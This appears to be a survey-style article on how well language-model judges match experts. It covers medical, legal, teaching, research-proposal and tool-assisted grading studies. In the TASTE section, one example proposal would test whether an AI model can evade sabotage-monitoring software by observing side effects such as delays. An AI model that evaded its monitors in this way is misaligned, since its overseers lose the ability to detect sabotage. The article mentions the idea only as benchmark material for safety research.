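Current models can do better than this. Three of the five judges were small, and all five ran with little or no reasoning. Physicians also disagree about HealthBench answers, which limits the score any judge could reach. More written explanation might not have helped, though. The official prompt, which calls for an explanation before the verdict, scored 0.062 lower than the guideline, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the explanation may not be the cause.

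### A Polish legal exam

The widest gap between a model judge and practitioners comes from an exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the 2025 exam shortly after the human candidates had taken it. In the written part, each model had to draft a ruling on a case that neither it nor the researchers had seen before. The models could search a database of statutes, commentary and earlier rulings.

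The official examining committee marked the rulings out of 100. A candidate needs at least 50 points and no fundamental errors to pass. GPT-4o then marked the same rulings, using an answer key with the correct legal analysis and a rubric drawn from the committee's documents.

| Model that wrote the ruling | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o | Use of law (of 30), committee | Use of law, GPT-4o | Analysis of facts (of 30), committee | Analysis of facts, GPT-4o |
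|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 | 5 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 | 8 | 27 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a Polish model) | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 | 4 | 25 |

The committee failed all three rulings, but GPT-4o's scores would have passed them all. GPT-4o's scores were also closer together, with 5 points between the best and worst rulings, compared with 29 for the committee. The committee's and GPT-4o's scores were close only on language and style, where the committee gave 7 points out of 10 to both GPT-4.1 and Claude, and GPT-4o gave them 8.

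According to the committee, Claude cited provisions that don't exist. GPT-4.1 invented a legal problem that wasn't in the case and supported it with irrelevant rulings. Its text looked so professional that the examiners at first took it for a sound judgment.

GPT-4o's comments on Bielik's ruling show that it noticed a legal error but underestimated its importance. The case turned on an incomplete document. According to the answer key, the buyer should have asked the bidder to supply the missing part under Article 107(2) of the procurement law. Bielik relied on Article 107(3) instead and, in the committee's view, misidentified the central issue. Although GPT-4o had the relevant law from the key, it called the wrong citation "a minor discrepancy" and gave the ruling 28 points out of 30.

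A single exam can't support a conclusion as broad as the paper's title. The comparison covers one case, three rulings and one judge model, GPT-4o, from 2024. The prompt also made the task harder than necessary. It required a fixed format with no other text, in which GPT-4o had to give the points for each criterion before listing the faults. And because GPT-4o marked no rulings by human candidates, we can't tell whether it overrates all legal writing or only fluent text from other models.

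Karp and colleagues had planned a blind assessment, but rules on the secrecy of exam questions prevented it, so the committee knew that AI had written the rulings. The examiners maintain that this didn't affect their marks. It may have had some effect, but bias is unlikely to explain gaps of 51, 60 and 77 points, especially since the committee gave GPT-4.1 18 points out of 20 for the construction of its ruling. Anyone can also easily confirm some of the faults, such as a citation of an article that doesn't exist. The study is good evidence that this judge, with this prompt, was useless for marking the exam, but it doesn't show how a 2026 model would do with a better procedure.

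### Language teachers and L2-Bench

A rubric and a reference answer can work much better than they did in the Polish exam. In *L2-Bench*, Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested judges on tasks from teaching English as a second language, such as planning a 45-minute lesson around a given text or helping a learner who panics when speaking.

Each of the benchmark's 1,000 tasks has a list of yes-or-no criteria with weights from −10 to +10. Some criteria are specific to one task. For example, the answer to the anxious learner should explain why speaking causes anxiety (+8) and offer ways to manage it (+7). Others apply to all tasks of the same type, such as showing empathy (+7), or to the whole benchmark, such as using language that suits the learner's level. Models drafted the tasks, criteria and reference answers, and experts revised and approved them. The judge receives one criterion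 at a time and replies only "true" or "false".

The judge test used 48 tasks for which practitioners had already marked Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers. The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with the practitioners' majority verdict on 326 criteria. They tried the prompt with and without the reference answer, and also tried asking the judges to write a critique before giving a verdict.

| Judge | Verdict only, with reference | Verdict only, no reference | Critique first, with reference |
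|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.1% | 89.4% | 85.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.2% | 88.1% | 84.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7% | 86.9% | 82.8% |

The best result, 91.1%, corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.746. Edgell and colleagues nevertheless chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score the benchmark because, when given the reference, it gave identical verdicts in three repeated runs on 76 criteria. This judge's result is 92.3% in the paper's main text but 90.2% in the detailed results.

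The accuracy is inflated because most criteria were easy to pass. The precision and recall published for DeepSeek imply that practitioners passed about 77% of the criteria, so a judge that passed everything would have been about 77% accurate. They also imply that DeepSeek wrongly passed nearly one in five of the criteria that practitioners failed. DeepSeek did far better than GPT-4o did on the Polish rulings, but a school that relied on it to catch bad lesson plans would still miss a fair number of faults.

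Practitioners agreed with each other 89.8% of the time, slightly less often than DeepSeek agreed with their majority verdict. The researchers point out that a majority verdict is easier to match than another person's, because it removes some of the individual raters' mistakes and quirks. DeepSeek's higher agreement therefore doesn't mean it is a better judge than a teacher.

Asking for a critique first lowered accuracy by about six points for all three judges. On mathematics and logic problems, by contrast, judges gained a great deal from reasoning before the verdict. The critique prompt also added three worked examples, so the critique may not account for the whole drop. But the result fits the one from HealthBench, and Jayarao and colleagues found something similar on safety questions, where a rubric helped more than free reasoning. When the task is to apply someone else's standard, there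 may be little to work out, and a long critique gives the judge more chances to adopt a stricter or looser reading of the criterion.

### Whether rubrics and references supply the missing expertise

A rubric and an answer key weren't enough for GPT-4o to grade the Polish exam successfully. One likely reason is that it had to decide for itself how many points to deduct for an error such as a misread article of law. The rubric offered up to 30 points for the correct choice and application of the law, and the answer key listed twelve findings without giving their value. In L2-Bench, experts had set the weight of every criterion beforehand, and the judge only had to decide whether the answer met it.

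The twelve findings in the Polish key could have been turned into yes-or-no checks. One check, weighted by its importance, might be whether the ruling recognises that the buyer should have asked for the missing document. Bielik's ruling would then probably have lost most of the points. Karp and colleagues didn't try this, and Edgell and colleagues didn't test their judges without criteria, so neither study measures how much the rubric contributes. Differences in the judges and in the quality of the answers could also explain part of the contrast.

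HealthBench is a reason for caution about small checks. Its graders also give one verdict per criterion, but the panel's macro-F1 was at most 0.689, whereas DeepSeek's on L2-Bench, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.88. The wording of the criteria may explain some of the gap. HealthBench's 34 criteria apply across many conversations, so a grader has to interpret them afresh for each patient. Many of L2-Bench's criteria concern something visible in the text, such as whether a lesson plan includes realistic timings. A rubric seems to replace expertise to the extent that its author has turned the expert's judgment into things a careful non-expert could look for.

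The reference answers in L2-Bench added only about two points, or some six verdicts out of 326. Human references helped far more in the finance test by Krumdick and colleagues, where many questions had a definite answer that the judge couldn't produce itself. In L2-Bench the references contained little that the models lacked. In blind comparisons with Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers, practitioners preferred the reference only 51.3% of the time, and when they marked the references, they passed just 80.9% of the criteria. They clearly preferred the reference in only one type of task, dealing with learners' emotions, by 64% to 36%.

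A reference answer therefore helps when it contains information that the judge lacks but can recognise in another answer. It helps less with judgments like the psychologist's that a suggested diagnosis was premature. No reference answer lists everything a bad answer might contain, so a judge comparing the two would still have to identify the harm without the reference's help.

### Why agreement among judges is not evidence of expertise

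Consulting practitioners is expensive, so developers often use several language models as judges and take their agreement as a sign that the verdict is right. This works if the models make unrelated mistakes, but models that share a mistake will agree on the wrong verdict.

Suppose that judge $j$ gives an answer the score

$$s_j = q + b + e_j$$

where $q$ is the quality that an expert would see, $b$ is an error common to all the judges (for example, a liking for detail) and $e_j$ is the judge's own random error. Let these three parts be independent, with variances of 1, 1 and 2. The scores of any two judges then have a correlation of (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, and half of that comes from the shared error. Averaging more judges shrinks the random part but leaves $b$ untouched:

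$$\text{correlation of the average of } k \text{ judges with } q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1 + 2/k}}$$

One judge has a correlation of 0.5 with the expert's view, and five judges together have a correlation of 0.65. Adding more judges never raises the correlation above 0.71.

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored each answer. The table gives the average correlation between the scores of two models, of two people, and of a model and a person.

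| What they scored | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer did the task | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Whether the answer contained made-up claims | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

When rating language and made-up claims, the model judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people. The first column alone does not show this gap. The gap was much smaller for ratings of whether an answer did the task, which raters could check against explicit requirements.

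The gap was wider in a separate set of health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, where raters chose the better of two answers. Judges agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.445 and with people at only 0.128. The comparison is with people's ratings in general rather than clinicians' verdicts, so some of the gap could reflect errors by the human raters, but the judges' agreement with each other doesn't show who was right.

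The correlation also depends on the choice of human target. When the researchers compared judges with the average of all three people instead of with one person at a time, the correlation for doing the task rose from 0.42 to 0.52, even though the judges' scores hadn't changed. That is above the 0.47 correlation between two people. The researchers avoided this mismatch in their main results by comparing judges and people with the same target.

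The researchers also averaged the judges' scores, which helped considerably. On the question about doing the task, the average of two judges matched the average of two people better than a third person did. On the other two questions, even five judges did not outperform the third person, and the researchers estimate that no number of these judges would. The remaining gap is small, however. On language, the projected limit corresponds to a correlation of about 0.40, against 0.43 for a single person. The projection rests on only five models.

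Han and Kim tested whether clearer rubrics make judges agree for the right reasons. Without using any human labels, they found the rubric clauses their five judges disagreed on most and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them. For comparison, the model also rewrote an equal number of other clauses, chosen at random. The judges scored news summaries, casual conversations and HealthBench answers with each version of the rubrics.

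On the news summaries, rewriting the rubric's disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows more than two raters. Rewriting random clauses had almost no effect. Agreement with human experts didn't measurably change. The rewriting gave the judges a common reading of the rubric, but the procedure had no way to make that reading match the experts'. For instance, a rubric that defined clarity as "covers every important point" would make the judges agree more with each other but less with the psychologists in Szymanski and colleagues' study.

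The HealthBench results are less conclusive. Agreement among the judges stayed about the same, and macro-F1 against the physicians' judgments fell by 0.023, which was not significant after correction for multiple testing. The researchers had rewritten only five of the 34 criteria, so a large effect was unlikely.

Agreement between model judges is easier to interpret when practitioners' labels are also available. In L2-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 gave the same verdict on 92.3% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.764. Their kappas with the practitioners' majority were almost as high, at 0.719 and 0.746, so the models apparently agreed for much the same reasons as the teachers. Without the teachers' labels, the models' agreement could just as well have reflected a shared misunderstanding of what makes a good lesson.

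## Choosing between research proposals

Even experts judging a research proposal have to predict whether the experiments will succeed and whether the results will matter, whereas clinicians, lawyers and teachers can compare an answer with the standards of their profession. A poor choice of proposal can waste months of work, and could waste far more if AI agents choose and run projects without supervision.

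*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing.

### Building the 92 pairs

The team started with 93 human-written proposals from a four-month research fellowship at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Claude Opus 4.6 read them and worked out questions that could have prompted them. The team added some questions of its own and kept 45. Opus then wrote 80 short proposals for each question, and filters, run mostly by models, cut these to three. One filter favoured proposals that resembled the human-written ones.

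One of the resulting 135 proposals would test whether an AI model could more easily evade software that monitors it for sabotage after observing side effects of the monitoring, such as delays. The experiment would compare attacks by models with and without this information.

Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, rated the proposals from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). For each question, four of them scored the three proposals and reported their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

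To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each rater's preferences with those of the two raters in the other pair.

| Rater's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The reported rise in agreement from 53% to 68% combines the effects of discussion and of keeping only confident judgments. Discussion alone didn't raise overall agreement. Agreement among confident judgments rose by nine points after discussion, but this could easily be chance, since there were only 76 such comparisons before discussion and 65 after.

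For the final benchmark, the team kept pairs in which one rater had strong confidence about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That rater's preference was treated as the correct answer. The two proposals could come from different questions, which allowed many more pairs. Among pairs from the same question, requiring the two-point gap raised agreement from 68% to 83%, though only 18 comparisons remained.

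These filters left 166 pairs, and one proposal appeared in 40 of them. The team therefore limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. One rater supplied the correct answer for 38 of these pairs, and that rater and two others together supplied it for 79, so the benchmark mostly measures how well a model predicts the judgments of three people.

### How the team estimated human accuracy

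In 74 of the 92 pairs, the proposals come from different questions, and often no second rater had scored both. To simulate a second opinion, the team took a score for each proposal from a randomly chosen rater who hadn't discussed it with the person who set the label, then picked the proposal with the higher score. This pick matched the label 77% of the time on the 85 pairs where the team could make the comparison without a tie.

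Suppose the label comes from a rater who gave proposal A a 4 and proposal B a 2. If a strict second rater gave A a 2 and a generous third rater gave B a 3, the simulated opinion would favour B, even though both might have preferred A if each had read both proposals. The team therefore thinks 77% is probably a slight underestimate. Agreement was 83% on the pairs where another rater had scored both proposals, but these were only 50 of the 92 pairs.

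The estimate also depends on which pairs the team removed to limit repetition. Removing pairs at random gave estimates from 70% to 82%. On the 52 pairs that contain none of the four most common proposals, human accuracy was about 70% and Fable 5's was 62%, a gap of 8 points instead of 17.

Expert disagreement also limits what a high score would mean. A model could match the raters and still be wrong, and the benchmark doesn't record how any of the projects would have turned out. If a model disagreed with the label because it foresaw that an experiment would fail, it would still lose the point.

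The team recorded the raters' discussions and had a model classify the reasons for disagreement. In 23% of cases, raters had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. In 17%, one rater had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading could prevent the misreadings, and an experiment could settle some of the conflicting expectations, but neither would settle how much weight to give novelty.

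### How the models scored

Each model received the raters' rubric and predicted which of two proposals a particular rater had scored higher. The team averaged each model's predictions over both orders of the proposals, with and without the questions that had prompted the proposals. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Released | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 60% |
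| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 59% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 41% |

With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points. The 19 models averaged 52%. If 19 models guessed independently, the best of them would typically score about 60%, so Fable 5's result is weak evidence of real ability. Its accuracy did rise with reasoning effort, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. But these tests all use the same 92 pairs, so the same lucky or unlucky cases could affect all of them.

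Small changes to the prompt also changed how the models ranked. When the team asked the models for their own opinion instead of a prediction of the rater's, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and Haiku 4.5 from 56% to 62%. Adding examples of the raters' earlier judgments to the rubric raised Kimi K3 from 59% to 66% but lowered Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. Judging from their explanations, the models appear to have often used the examples to find shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular rater liked.

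Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs from different questions, scoring 69%. Together with its overall score, this implies that it got only about 4 of the 18 pairs from the same question right, which is well below chance. It seems to have consistently favoured something that the raters didn't.

A likely cause is that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question. Both the raters and the models had a rubric instruction to ignore this, because the team considered all the proposals relevant enough. Yet 42% of the models' explanations for pairs from the same question were based mainly on the question, compared with 5% for the other pairs. Hiding the question improved accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs. This weakness could matter in practice because a developer who generates several ideas for one problem and has a model pick the best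 is relying on this kind of comparison.

### Too little time and no search

One objection is that neither the raters nor the models had a fair chance to form a considered opinion. Raters had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. The models had no web search. This could matter because the rubric penalised ideas that a well-known paper had already covered, and the models had to recognise those from memory.

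Another objection is that the people could discuss and revise their judgments, while the models couldn't. The benchmark's creators reply that a capable reasoning model should use a large thinking budget more efficiently than a scripted discussion would. They accept that, more precisely, models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals. The results give some reason to doubt that time alone is the problem, since Fable 5 was the only model that improved with more reasoning in both formats, but they don't rule out a benefit from search or from discussion between models.

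### Approving unsound research plans

TASTE's labels depend on many kinds of judgment, including how important a project is. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower question of whether the proposed experiments could properly test the hypothesis. A plan might fail, for example, because it lacks a suitable comparison or lets information from the test data leak into training.

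The proposals come from papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 to ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Its reviewers score the soundness of each paper separately from its novelty and presentation. Ho's team kept papers on which fairly confident reviewers agreed. They labeled papers with an average soundness score of 3 or more as sound and those with 2 or less as unsound, and discarded the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan from each paper, leaving out the results. This produced 641 sound and 458 unsound proposals.

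Twelve models classified each proposal, first with a standard prompt and then with a strict one containing an instruction to reject anything not clearly strong. The table shows the share of unsound proposals they rejected and the share of sound ones they accepted.

| Model | Unsound rejected, standard | Sound accepted, standard | Unsound rejected, strict | Sound accepted, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
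| GPT-4o | 5.5% | 98.9% | 87.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0% | 96.1% | 89.1% | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% | 97.2% | 72.2% | 66.4% |
| Average of 12 models | 26.0% | 91.8% | 80.1% | 36.2% |

With the standard prompt, the models approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals on average. A judge with these average rates would be almost useless as a filter, because about 63% of the proposals it approved would be sound, compared with 58% if it approved everything.

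The strict prompt cut wrong approvals to 19.9% but led the models to reject most of the sound proposals. Average balanced accuracy was 59% with the standard prompt and 58% with the strict one. The strict prompt mostly made the models less willing to approve proposals, without making them better at telling sound ones from unsound ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, with balanced accuracy rising from 63% to 69%.

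The models could spot gross errors. When Ho's team altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Looking up related papers was not enough to catch more ordinary flaws reliably. ScholarEval, an agent that retrieves research literature before judging, approved nearly everything at most of the thresholds tested. At the strictest, it still approved 65.7% of the unsound proposals in the subset the researchers examined.

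### What reviewers' labels can show

The ICLR reviewers read complete papers, while the models saw only plans. A reviewer might give a low soundness score because the researchers ran a well-designed experiment badly or drew too strong a conclusion from it. A model that approved the plan would then be right, but the benchmark would count its verdict as an error. Good results could also make a reviewer more forgiving of a weak design.

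Reviewers had seen the full papers, so Ho and colleagues also had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone. The models approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound, and 65.3% of those that the reviewers had labelled unsound among the same 327. The reviewers' access to the full papers therefore doesn't fully explain the models' leniency.

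The two sets of human labels still differed considerably. The published rates imply that they agreed on 260 of the 327 proposals, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.53. The experts rejected 50 of the 119 proposals that reviewers had rated sound, but accepted only 17 of the 208 that reviewers had rated unsound. Some plans probably looked weak without the details or results in the full paper.

These counts also give a rough human baseline, with the experts reaching a balanced accuracy of 75% against the reviewers' labels. The models averaged 59% on the same proposals with the standard prompt, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 69%. But only one expert judged each proposal, so the test can't measure how often two experts with the same information would agree. The selection also leaves out papers with middling scores or divided reviewers, which are probably the hardest cases.

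Publication venues and citation counts could provide many more labels, and Ho's team cites research that uses them to model scientific taste. But like reviewers' scores, these measures reflect how a finished project turned out. They may also reflect the authors' reputations and how fashionable the topic was.

### Finished papers and measurable results

A model did much better in a study of finished papers. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers, mostly in economics and social science, and publishes their reviews. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Pro 60 of these papers and the same guidelines as the human evaluators. Both rated the papers by percentile on seven criteria. GPT-5 Pro's ranking of the papers on overall quality agreed with the human evaluators' rankings at least as well as theirs agreed with each other.

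This is consistent with the results from SoundnessBench, because a finished paper contains the results and a defence of the methods, which leaves the judge much less to predict. Rankings can also agree even when the model is more lenient than the expert. If an expert gives three papers 30, 60 and 90 and a model gives them 70, 75 and 80, the rankings match perfectly, but at a cutoff of 50 the model would approve all three papers and the expert only two. Klotzbücher and colleagues did find that GPT-5 Pro kept its ratings within a narrow range. It also varied in how well it identified problems the experts had raised.

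The human evaluators often disagreed too, so matching their level of agreement is a modest standard. Meeting that standard supports using GPT-5 Pro as an additional rater, but not relying on it alone to decide which research is sound.

Models can also do well before a project is finished if they get feedback along the way. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks with measurable outcomes. The model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. Sherburn measured efficiency by how much computing the experiments needed to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

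TASTE included older models, so the difference in results may partly reflect progress between versions. The tasks also differ in that a model that picks a poor experiment in TasteVal can see the result and change course, whereas in TASTE it has to judge the idea without trying it. TasteVal also fixes the research problem in advance, so the model never has to decide whether the problem is worth solving.

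## Apple's evaluation agent: giving an existing judge search and code tools

A judge can get outside evidence, for example by running the code it is judging or searching the web for a disputed fact, much as the models in TasteVal could run experiments. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Apple that adds such tools to an existing judge. The tools helped a lot in some tests, but in others an improved prompt did about as well or better.

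### Evidence the judge doesn't have

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of evidence that an ordinary judge's prompt may lack. One is the result of an action, such as a program's output or the files an agent has changed. The other is a fact that the judge never learned or can't recall reliably, such as the current recommended dose of a drug.

A judge with tools can gather this evidence in steps. At step t it takes an action $a_t$, such as a web search, gets back a result $r_t$, and adds it to its findings so far, $f_t$:

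$$f_{t+1} = u(f_t, a_t, r_t)$$

Here u is the rule for updating the findings. After the last step T, another rule g turns the findings into the verdict, $g(f_T)$. The sequence of actions can be fixed in advance or depend on earlier results.

You and colleagues counted the tools in 34 papers on tool-using judges. Half of the papers describe judges that run code.

| Tool | Papers (of 34) |
|---|---|
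| Running code | 17 |
| Web search | 13 |
| Search of a fixed collection of documents or data | 8 |
| Vision models | 7 |
| Calculators, equation solvers and theorem provers | 5 |

Giving a judge outside evidence can help more than using a better judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested three judges, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to the far more expensive Claude Opus 4.8, on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a source. Without the source, the judges' balanced accuracy differed by at most 0.022. In another of the paper's tests, giving a judge the source article raised balanced accuracy to 0.769, entirely because false alarms fell from 80% to 31%. That judge received the right document, however, while a judge that searches the web has to find it.

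### How the agent reaches a verdict

Apple's system compares two answers to the same prompt. First, a language model reads each answer and decides which of three tools suit it. For the code tool, it judges whether running code might help. For the maths checker, it judges whether the answer involves arithmetic that needs careful checking. For the fact-checker, it answers a longer list of questions, including whether the text resembles an encyclopedia page and how likely a web search is to help, on a scale from 0 to 5.

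If no tool suits either answer, the system returns the ordinary judge's verdict. If tools suit only one of the two answers, it chooses at random between the ordinary judge and the tools. Otherwise it runs each selected tool once per answer.

The code tool uses OpenAI's code interpreter, which lets a model write and run programs. The model is told to treat the answer as a student's work, think of tests and run them. The maths checker uses the same interpreter with a different prompt, because an ordinary code tool had worked poorly on maths in early trials. In the final step, a model sees the original prompt, both answers and only the conclusion of each check. It then writes a short justification and picks an answer.

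Checking with the code tool is less reliable than using a formal proof checker such as Lean. The computer runs the tests correctly, but a model chooses them and interprets the results. If a sorting program fails only on an empty list and the model never tries one, every test will pass.

The fixed steps seem to have been necessary for these models. When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o search and a code interpreter without the steps, its scores on four datasets stayed about the same or fell. With one prompt, it often ignored the required format, so a program couldn't extract a verdict. The researchers didn't test the steps without the tools, so some of the agent's gains may come from examining each answer separately or from the extra computation.

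### Checking a long answer claim by claim

The fact-checker adapts SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues published in 2024 to measure the accuracy of long answers. SAFE checks each fact separately, because a long answer can contain dozens of facts and a judge that reads it in one go may miss a wrong date in the middle.

One pair of answers in the Apple test is about the Leaning Tower of Pisa. The worse answer includes the statement that "the final design included nine stories". The tool would handle this statement in four steps:

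1. A model splits the answer into separate facts, including this one.
2. It rewrites the fact so that it makes sense alone, as "The final design of the Leaning Tower of Pisa included nine stories."
3. It searches the web, up to three times by default.
4. It reads the search results and marks the fact true or false.

The agent's final step then receives a list of facts with a tick or a cross beside each. The original SAFE also discards facts irrelevant to the question. Findeis and colleagues removed this filter because they considered any false statement relevant when comparing two answers. They left the final model to judge which errors matter most.

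Splitting the text into claims seems fairly reliable. Two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026). Only one claim misrepresented the original, though another 13 didn't make sense alone. *CREDENCE* (2026) notes that splitting too finely can still cause errors. For example, "the bridge was Europe's longest until 1998" may be true, but the fragment "the bridge was Europe's longest" could lead a search to the current record holder.

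The search results are a more serious weakness, because the tool relies on the model's own judgment to decide whether a web page is reliable. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) replaced tool results with plausible but false ones. On average, 14 models adopted the false web search results 68.0% of the time, sometimes abandoning an answer they had got right without the tool. Telling the models to verify results reduced the problem. These models were answering questions, but a judge that reads search results faces the same risk.

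Checking every claim also takes much more work than ordinary judging, which needs one model call. If two answers contain 25 claims each, the tool needs about 100 calls to rewrite and judge the claims, plus up to 150 searches. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes a later method, FastFact, that reduces the number of searches by first using the model's own confidence to settle some claims.

### Better tools or a better prompt

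Findeis and colleagues built three new test sets because judges already did very well on parts of RewardBench. For the factual test, GPT-4o-mini wrote two answers to each of 100 questions, and the researchers put one to three wrong names, numbers or dates into one answer from each pair. The code test pairs correct solutions to 310 competition problems from the APPS dataset with failed attempts by GPT-4. The maths test pairs GPT-4o's wrong answers to 116 school word problems from GSM8k with the published solutions.

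The judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, all well behind current models. The simple prompt asked only which text was better. A longer prompt, from the ArenaHard benchmark, had the judge write its own answer first. The table includes a further maths test on RewardMATH, an existing set of 483 problems.

| Test | Judge and prompt | Without tools | With the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple | 63% | 81% |
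| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 78% | 80% |
| Competition code | GPT-3.5 Turbo, simple | 31% | 71% |
| Competition code | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, simple | 75.4% | 92.8% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 87.9% | 92.6% |

On the factual answers, a better prompt raised the ordinary judge's agreement with the correct labels by 15 points. Adding tools to that prompt raised agreement by only two more points, about two pairs out of 100, which could easily be chance. The agent scored about the same with either prompt because it returned the ordinary judge's verdict in only 2.2% of cases. The tools' apparent benefit therefore depended mostly on how poor the original prompt was.

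The agent did slightly better than three non-expert annotators, who chose the factually correct answer 77% of the time when they didn't call a tie. The researchers suggest that people may tire or run out of time when checking many facts.

On the 116 word problems, the agent's agreement stayed near 56%, which is indistinguishable from chance with so few pairs. GPT-4o with the ArenaHard prompt and no tools beat every version of the agent.

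One of these problems shows why running code may not help. A lemon tree costs $90 to plant and earns $7.50 a year after expenses, and the question is how many years it will take before the owner "starts earning money". GPT-4o divided 90 by 7.5 and answered 12. The published answer is 13, because the owner only breaks even in year 12. A program would confirm the arithmetic behind both answers, since the disagreement is about what "starts earning money" means.

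The test is also biased towards failure, because the researchers chose problems that GPT-4o had got wrong and then used GPT-4o as a judge. On RewardMATH, which wasn't selected this way, the agent beat the ArenaHard prompt by almost five points. The poor result on the word problems therefore doesn't show that code is useless for judging mathematics.

Prompt wording may affect newer judges differently. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, varied the prompt for ten recent reasoning models marking answers to very difficult questions. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, and the prompt rarely changed this. Detailed prompts did change the kind of mistake, lowering the share of errors in which a judge approved a wrong answer by 28.9 percentage points.

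Those judges had a much easier task because they saw the correct answer. The accuracy figure is also somewhat circular, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff labelled 553 of the 600 answers using the judges' own verdicts, wherever at least 90% of the set-ups agreed. The results are a reason to check leniency as well as accuracy when changing a prompt, but they don't show that wording no longer matters for judges that don't see the correct answer.

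### Misleading style, noisy tests and unsuitable tools

The largest gain, on competition code, is partly due to a flaw in the test. The ordinary judges all scored between 26% and 42%, worse than chance, so they must have consistently preferred something about the wrong solutions. GPT-4 wrote all the wrong solutions, while the correct ones came from the original dataset. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the judges favoured code that resembled their own.

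Other research makes this plausible. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Crupi and colleagues in which model judges underestimated the correctness of human-written code. A judge that ignored style but couldn't assess the code at all would score 50%, which is 12 points higher than the ArenaHard prompt alone. So 12 of the 34 points that the agent added could come from no longer being misled by style. The agent's 72% is still well above chance, so running the code probably helped too.

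On simple coding tasks, the agent lowered agreement by up to 9 points. GPT-4-class judges were already right on more than 97% of these pairs, so tools could correct at most three verdicts in every 100, while a badly designed test or a misread error message could make a correct verdict wrong. The researchers also suggest that noise from running the code may have contributed.

On general chat and safety questions, which the tools were not designed for, the agent used the ordinary judge 73.9% of the time, and agreement fell by no more than about two points. The researchers inspected 30 of these questions where the agent had used a tool and chosen wrongly. The ordinary judge had also been wrong on 18 of them. The agent had picked an unsuitable tool on 9, including 6 of those 18. For example, it sometimes fact-checked two replies to a harmful request and chose the more accurate one, when it should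 have chosen the one that refused.

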